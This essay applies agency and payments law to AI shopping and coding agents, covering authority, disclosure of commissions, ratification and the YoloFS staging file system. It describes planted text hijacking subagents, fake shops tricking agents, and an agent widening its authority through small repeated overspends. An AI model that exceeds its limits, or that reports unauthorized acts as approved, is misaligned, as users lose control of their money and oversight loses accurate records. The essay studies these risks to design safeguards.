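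Suppose a woman lends her debit card and PIN to her nephew so that he can buy $40 of groceries, and he spends $400. He had no authority to spend the other $360, but under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation in *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, she is "fully liable" for what he spent until she notifies the bank. If she calls on Tuesday, she is liable for what he spent on Monday but not for what he spends on Wednesday.

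The rule makes sense for the bank, which sees a valid card and a correct PIN but doesn't know that the card was meant only for groceries. The cardholder chose the nephew, and she can stop him with one phone call.

An access device can be a card, a PIN or any other means of starting a transfer, so the login that a user gives a shopping agent may well count as one. If she tells the agent to spend no more than $30 and it spends $300, the regulation's wording is hard to apply, because software is not a "person". A court might treat the company that runs the agent as the person she gave the login to. Or it might treat the payment as her own, made with a tool, in which case no other person started it and it isn't unauthorized. Either way, she probably couldn't make the bank cover the loss, which is another reason to set the $30 limit on the card itself.

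The CFPB's interpretation treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. If a fake shop tricks the agent into typing in her card number and the thieves then use it, she has a good argument that the interpretation covers her, even though the thieves deceived her software and not her. If the fake shop instead gets her to approve a payment that she then makes herself, she started the transfer and is in much the same position as Mrs Philipp.

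### What the agent has to disclose

The aunt may have to accept the bank's charge, but her nephew still spent $360 of her money without permission, and she can ask him for it back. Legally, what a principal knew matters much more in a dispute with her own agent than in one with a third party.

The clearest rule is section 8.06 of the *Restatement*, on consent to disloyalty. It requires good faith, disclosure, fair dealing, and consent to a specific act or an expected type of act. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains why this rule is much stricter than the ordinary rules on authority. She compares the consent it requires to the consent that excuses a deliberate injury, which must amount to "willingness in fact" that the act should happen. Agreeing to have an agent does not mean being willing to suffer whatever the agent may do.

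DeMott contrasts this with the consent that binds a principal to outsiders. The principal gives that consent once, in advance, and it stays in the background while the agent negotiates. It can later bind her to a deal within its scope even if she no longer wants the deal. An ordinary agreement can also be effective even if one side withheld material facts. Consent to disloyalty can't work in either of these ways, because the principal has made herself vulnerable by trusting the agent and expects its loyalty without having to bargain for it.

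Suppose a user approves the prompt "Order this printer, $350". The company that provides her AI agent receives a $40 commission for steering buyers to that model, which the prompt did not mention and the shop knows nothing about. The sale still binds her, because the shop received a valid order and the bank a valid instruction. But if the provider owes her an agent's legal duties, her approval did not excuse the commission, and she may have a claim to it.

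These answers are consistent because they allocate different risks. The shop can't see what the prompt left out and can't easily find out. If buyers could cancel whenever their own agents had misled them, every sale would be uncertain. The provider wrote the prompt, or trained the model that did, and could have disclosed the commission in a few words. If the shop had secretly paid the commission itself, its position would be weaker, because it could hardly claim a reasonable belief that the agent was acting properly.

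Section 8.06 also treats the careless approver differently from the misinformed one. The agent has to disclose the facts, but the section does not require the principal to study them. If the prompt reads "Order this printer, $350. We earn $40 from this sale" and the principal presses "yes" without looking, the provider has a strong case that she consented. The case would be much weaker if the same sentence were on page 40 of the terms of service, because hiding a fact where nobody will read it is not fair dealing. The experiments suggest a harder case, in which a provider discloses everything in plain words, but in the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, knowing from its own data that almost nobody reads by then. A court that took good faith seriously might ask why the provider chose that moment.

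Section 8.06 covers only acts that would otherwise breach the agent's duties to the principal, such as taking a commission or dealing with itself. It does not require every approval to be well informed. If an honest agent proposes `make clean` without knowing that the Makefile deletes the source code, the section does not apply. But an approver can still go wrong by relying on the agent's account, as automated approvers did when they saw that account instead of a card made from the call. Designers therefore have reason to adopt the section's disclosure requirement even where no conflict of interest exists.

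The other limit is that the company must be the user's agent. DeMott discusses *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, a case about a website where travellers named the price they would pay for a hotel room. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and kept the difference without telling them. The travellers argued that Priceline was their agent and had taken a secret profit. They lost because the court did not accept that Priceline was their agent, and an ordinary seller need not disclose its margin. A company that sells a shopping agent could try the same defence, but it would have to explain why it had told customers that the agent works for them.

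### Authority that nobody gave

An automated approver's review of a command does not count as the user's own understanding of it. When auto mode lets a command through, any authority for it has to come from something a person did earlier, such as asking for the task or choosing the mode. That earlier act may give little authority. A user who merely dismissed the notice that auto mode was now the default has not approved any particular command, and her silence is weak evidence that she accepts whatever the classifier lets through. The classifier's approval shows that a command passed a safety check, which is useful to know but is not evidence of what she wanted.

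An action can also lose its connection to what the user approved when one agent passes work to another. In Anthropic's description of its own product, a main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, which receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear. Every task therefore looks fully authorized in the subagent's conversation. If the user asked for a report on old branches and the main agent tells a subagent to delete them, a classifier given only that conversation would probably treat the deletion as the user's direct order. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the main agent hands over the task, while the deletion can still be traced to the main agent rather than the user. It checks the subagent's actions again before the results go back, in case planted text has taken over the subagent in the meantime.

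Agency law supports the same caution, because apparent authority has to come from the principal's conduct and an agent can't create it by claiming to have permission. When one program sends another the message "the user approved this", the message is a report of an approval, and it may be true, mistaken or invented. The second program can rely on that report to read a file, but before deleting anything it should check for the approval in a record that the first program can't write to.

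Even a careful and well-informed user can approve only what she has the authority to permit. She can let an agent delete her own branches but not her colleagues', however clearly the prompt lists them. The same problem arises with websites. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop from a user's Amazon account. Amazon argues that the customer's permission does not replace its own, and that it may decide which software enters its site. Perplexity answers that the agent acts for the customer and should be able to do whatever she could do on the site herself.

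Amazon and the agent's provider both accept that the customer gave her approval. They dispute whether her account gives her the right to let another person or an agent use it for her. If it doesn't, her approval still counts between her and the provider, so she can't complain that the agent bought the printer she asked for. But the approval gives the provider no defence against Amazon, because she had no right to let the agent in and so could not give the provider that right.

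## Approval given after the agent has acted

Sometimes a user gives her approval only after the agent has acted, when she can still accept or reject what it did but can no longer prevent it. For example, Claude Code's auto mode lets file edits through for the user to inspect later. A user may also discover an unauthorized purchase only when it is delivered.

Ratification is the legal term for accepting an unauthorized act after it has been done. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes section 4.01 of the *Restatement*, under which a principal ratifies by affirming an act that someone else has already done. The act then has the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. Ratification settles whether the act binds the principal, and often whether she can still blame the agent, but it comes too late to settle whether the agent was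 allowed to act.

### The letter in the post

DeMott gives the example of a literary agent who signs a contract while a letter widening his authority is still in the post. Suppose, for instance, that an author has told the agent to sell only the British rights to her novel. On Monday she writes that he may also sell the American rights. On Tuesday, before the letter arrives, he signs an American contract in her name.

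The author already wanted him to have this power, but he lacked actual authority. Under section 3.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, actual authority comes from what the principal communicates to the agent, as the agent reasonably understands it. On Tuesday he knew only of the narrower instruction, so by signing he breached his duty under section 8.09 to stay within his authority, even though he happened to do what she wanted.

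A letter that arrives on Wednesday doesn't authorize a contract the agent made on Tuesday, because the letter covers future deals and its author didn't know about this one when she wrote it. If she then learns the terms and accepts them, the contract binds her as if the agent had had authority on Tuesday. As DeMott explains in *Ratification*, she also normally gives up her claims against the agent, and he can claim his commission.

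Suppose a user raises her agent's spending limit from $500 to $1,000, but the agent is still using the old limit when it places an $800 order. She may be happy to keep the goods, but the log should record the order as unauthorized and later accepted. Recording it as authorized would hide that the agent exceeded the limit it was using.

A message that expands an agent's authority should take effect only once the agent has read it, while a "stop" should take effect as soon as the software receives it. Under both rules, the agent has only the narrower permission while a message is in transit.

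### What counts as acceptance

Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) describes a bike-shop owner who gives an assistant five dollars to buy a cup of coffee. The assistant instead buys a $12,000 Italian espresso machine on the owner's account, so that there will always be good coffee. The assistant probably had no actual authority to buy it, but suppose the owner tries the machine and likes it.

She can ratify the purchase because the assistant made it on her behalf. Under section 4.03, a person can ratify an act only if whoever performed it was acting as her agent or claimed to be. In a case about unlawful text-message advertising, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the companies that benefited could not ratify the sender's acts, because the sender was not their agent and did not claim to be. Section 4.04 also requires that the principal existed when the act took place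 and has legal capacity when she ratifies it.

The owner has to show her acceptance in some observable way, though American law doesn't require her to tell the seller. The Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019) recounts an illustration from the *Restatement* in which a car salesman, without authority to speak publicly for the dealer, defames a competitor on television. The dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating him on the appearance. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an agent's report that describes an unauthorized action could ratify that action in the same way.

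To ratify an agent's act, the user must accept that particular act. DeMott discusses a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund, and the insurer argued that by keeping this money he had ratified the settlement. The court refused to decide this without further facts, because the client had signed nothing stating that accepting the fund's money would have that effect. Similarly, a user who writes "great work" under a summary that omits a purchase has not accepted the purchase.

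### Knowledge, silence and kept benefits

Under section 4.06, a principal must know the material facts, or choose to accept the act while aware that she doesn't know them. *Henderson* shows how broadly the second condition can apply. USA Funds owned defaulted student loans, and its contractor hired debt collectors. In three audits, USA Funds found that collectors had called borrowers on numbers the borrowers hadn't given permission to use. It recommended "corrective action", but didn't object when the contractor kept using the same collectors, and it kept accepting the loan payments.

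Two of the three judges held that a jury could find USA Funds had ratified unlawful calls, either because it knew about them or because it ignored facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. The third disagreed. The Ninth Circuit's own model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, sounds stricter because it requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

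Under the rule in *Henderson*, a user who accepts forty changed files without opening any of them may have ratified the changes, since she knows she hasn't looked. But if she relies on a summary that doesn't mention that the agent deleted a folder, and she has no reason to suspect an omission, her acceptance doesn't ratify the deletion.

Keeping a benefit can also count as acceptance, but only if the principal knows the facts while she can still return it. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), a principal had already resold some property when he learned that his agent had bought it without authority to do so on those terms. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that he had not ratified the purchase by taking the benefit, because he could no longer return the property. Likewise, if an AI agent buys a $31 carton of eggs and the user eats them before seeing the receipt, she has not accepted the price.

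Silence can also count as approval. A Texas court in *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate* quotes the *Restatement*'s general test for silence, which is whether a reasonable person who disagreed would have said so. The Washington Supreme Court (1905) applied a similar rule to a principal who had said nothing for months after an agent departed from instructions. A user who reads in a weekly report that her agent has started paying for faster delivery, and lets it continue, is in a similar position. If she never opens the report, her silence is much weaker evidence of approval, because she may not know there is anything to object to.

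### All of it, and in time

Suppose the espresso machine was cheap because it came with a five-year service contract. Under section 4.07, the owner can't keep the machine at that price and refuse the service contract. The notes to California's jury instruction (Justia, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*) also say that a principal cannot split a transaction. Splitting the purchase would bind the seller to a deal it never made. When the owner ratifies the purchase, she also takes on the legal consequences of any false statement the assistant used to get the seller's agreement.

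The timing of approval matters because the principal can wait to see how the deal turns out before deciding. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. If another shop cuts the price of the same machine to $10,000, the owner can reject the purchase and buy there. If the price rises to $14,000, she can accept the original deal. Meanwhile, the seller may have turned away other buyers.

American law limits this advantage. Under section 4.05, the seller may withdraw at any time before the owner ratifies, and ratification comes too late if circumstances have already made it unfair to the seller. Under section 4.08, if the owner led the seller to believe she had ratified, and the seller changed its position to its detriment as a result, she may be unable to deny the ratification. English law doesn't allow the seller to withdraw, because a later ratification takes effect from the date of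 the original act. German law lets the seller demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal.

### When the agent still has to answer for it

Ratification usually releases the agent from the principal's claims, so the bike-shop owner can't accept the machine and then sue the assistant for buying it. Section 4.02 makes an exception when the principal ratifies to avoid a loss. In one illustration, an agent lends the principal's money without authority, and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal ratifies the loan by filing a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what she can, but this doesn't release the agent.

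Other legal systems give the principal more control over what she forgives. French and Belgian law let her ratify an act while expressly reserving her rights against the agent. In English law, she can ratify an act for one purpose but not another.

The exception for avoiding a loss fits many mistakes by AI agents. Suppose a user sets a budget of $600 for a flight, and her agent books a non-refundable one for $900. She will probably take the flight to avoid losing the whole $900. She should still be able to ask the company that provides the agent for the extra $300. A record showing only that she kept the booking would make her seem more satisfied than she was.

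The four readings also apply to approval given afterwards. On the literal reading, the user accepts the booking exactly as made. On the purpose reading, some apparent overreach needs no ratification because the original request already covered it, but her $600 limit rules that out here. The effects reading becomes easier to apply because she can see many of the effects rather than having to foresee them. On the agency-law reading, her acceptance can make the booking binding, but it can't retroactively give the agent reasonable grounds to believe she wanted to spend $900.

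### Changes that wait for a person

Some software lets an agent finish its work before a person decides whether the changes take effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer. The agent sees its edits as if they had been applied, but the user's files stay as they were.

After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so that it can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user sees the net result as files added, modified, deleted or renamed. The agent can't commit these changes, but the user can commit them, discard them or leave them waiting.

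Committing the changes is better understood as approving a delayed effect in advance than as ratifying a past action. The agent already had permission to work in the separate layer, much as an assistant may draft a letter for someone else to sign. It had no permission to change the real files, which stay as they are until the user says yes, so she loses only time if she says no.

Her decision does resemble ratification in one useful way, because she can judge finished work. She can see that `make clean` removed the source code from the layer instead of having to guess what the command will do. No seller is involved, so the rule against partial acceptance has no purpose here. She could sensibly keep two changed files and reject a third, though the paper describes a single choice for the whole session.

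Approval is closer to ratification in systems that change the real files first and rely on undoing any damage. Wu and colleagues cite GoEx, a 2024 design that lets actions run, limits the damage they can do, and leaves a person to check them afterwards. File edits in auto mode are similar, since they are already in the project when the user sees them. The timing of the approval may not matter much if the change is easy to undo, but it matters more if another program has already used the changed file.

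The YoloFS researchers tested the system on 11 small projects in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, but they stayed in the layer, where the user could still reject them. In one of these three, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.

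These three cases depend on the user's review, which the experiment didn't test. People might miss the deleted folder too, especially in a long list of changes. The researchers also found that on 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced interruptions to 0.4 per task, from 0.9 with Claude Code alone. But they counted only requests that held up the agent, so these figures don't include the time a user would spend on the final review.

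### Sent emails and completed payments

A separate layer can't hold back every effect of an agent's actions. Once an agent has read a password, discarding its file changes won't make the password secret again. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, and refuses the request if nobody answers in time. Caper similarly can't reverse effects that leave its container.

A sent email also can't be taken back. If an agent sends a client a price the user hadn't agreed to, she can accept the offer or write to the client to disown it, but the client has already seen the price. If the agent has completed a payment, she may be able to get a refund, but that depends on the shop or the bank. The purchase may also bind her whether or not she ratifies it, if the shop reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority.

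For such actions, a later review can help to assign blame and correct the agent's future behavior, but the user can no longer stop the action. A company that advertises human review should state whether it happens before or after the agent acts. Often the designer can move the review earlier by having the agent save the email as a draft or fill the shopping cart without paying. The user then gets most of the benefit of seeing finished work while she can still say no. This delays the action, and the facts may change while a draft waits.

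### Should repeated acceptance widen the agent's authority?

Ratifying a past act can also affect what the agent may do next. The *Restatement* warns in a comment that a principal who regularly applauds departures from instructions may widen the agent's authority. DeMott quotes a related comment to section 2.02, which says that if the principal knew of similar past acts and let them pass, this helps show that the agent understood its instructions reasonably. If the bike-shop owner praises the assistant for every purchase over the limit, the assistant may eventually have good reason to think she doesn't mean the limit seriously.

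If she has paid for several unauthorized orders from the same shop without complaint, the shop may reasonably believe that the assistant has authority to place the next one. Objecting on paper may not prevent this sort of inference. In *Henderson*, USA Funds recommended corrective action but kept accepting the benefits when nothing changed.

There are good reasons to let an AI agent learn from acceptance in the same way. People's choices often show what they want more accurately than a limit they set months ago. If a user has knowingly kept ten grocery orders that were a dollar or two over budget, an agent that stops to ask about the eleventh is wasting her time. It also seems unfair for her to accept every overspend that works out well, give no sign that she objects to the practice, and then blame the provider for the first one that works out badly. DeMott describes the same one-sided option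 between a principal and a seller.

A user's acceptance of what an agent has done is often poor evidence that she wants it to do the same thing again. She may keep a $900 flight because she can't get her money back, or say nothing about an email because it has already been sent. She may also have accepted the work without noticing that the agent exceeded its authority. Repeated approvals can reflect tiredness more than preference.

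Even a user who pays attention sees the result more clearly than the risk. Suppose an agent deletes old files without making a copy, and each deletion has a 5% chance of destroying work the user needs. The chance that 19 deletions in a row do no harm is 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or about 38%. The user could thank the agent after each of those 19 deletions, but the twentieth would be just as risky as the first. Her thanks show that she liked the results, but they don't show that she would have agreed to the risk.

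Learning from acceptance also gives the agent a way to widen its own authority. It could exceed a $500 limit by $20, then by $50, then by $100, with each step too small for the user to bother sending anything back, and she would end up with a higher limit that she never chose. This could happen without the agent planning it. If its training rewards completed tasks whose results users keep, it may learn that acting first works better than asking.

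The arguments against treating past acceptance as permission are stronger where a limit protects money, data or other people. An agent can reasonably use past acceptance to choose among options it is already allowed to take, such as which brand of coffee to buy. It shouldn't use acceptance to raise a spending limit or to start deleting files without keeping a copy. In those cases the agent has seen only that the user kept the result, and it can easily ask whether she wants to change the rule.

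YoloFS already separates these decisions for file access. When the agent tries to open a protected file, the user can allow it once or set a rule for the future, and the agent can't change that rule. After an overspend, an agent could offer the same choice by saying, "I spent $540, which is $40 over your limit. Do you want to keep this order? Should I raise the limit for future orders?" The user can then keep the order without raising the limit.
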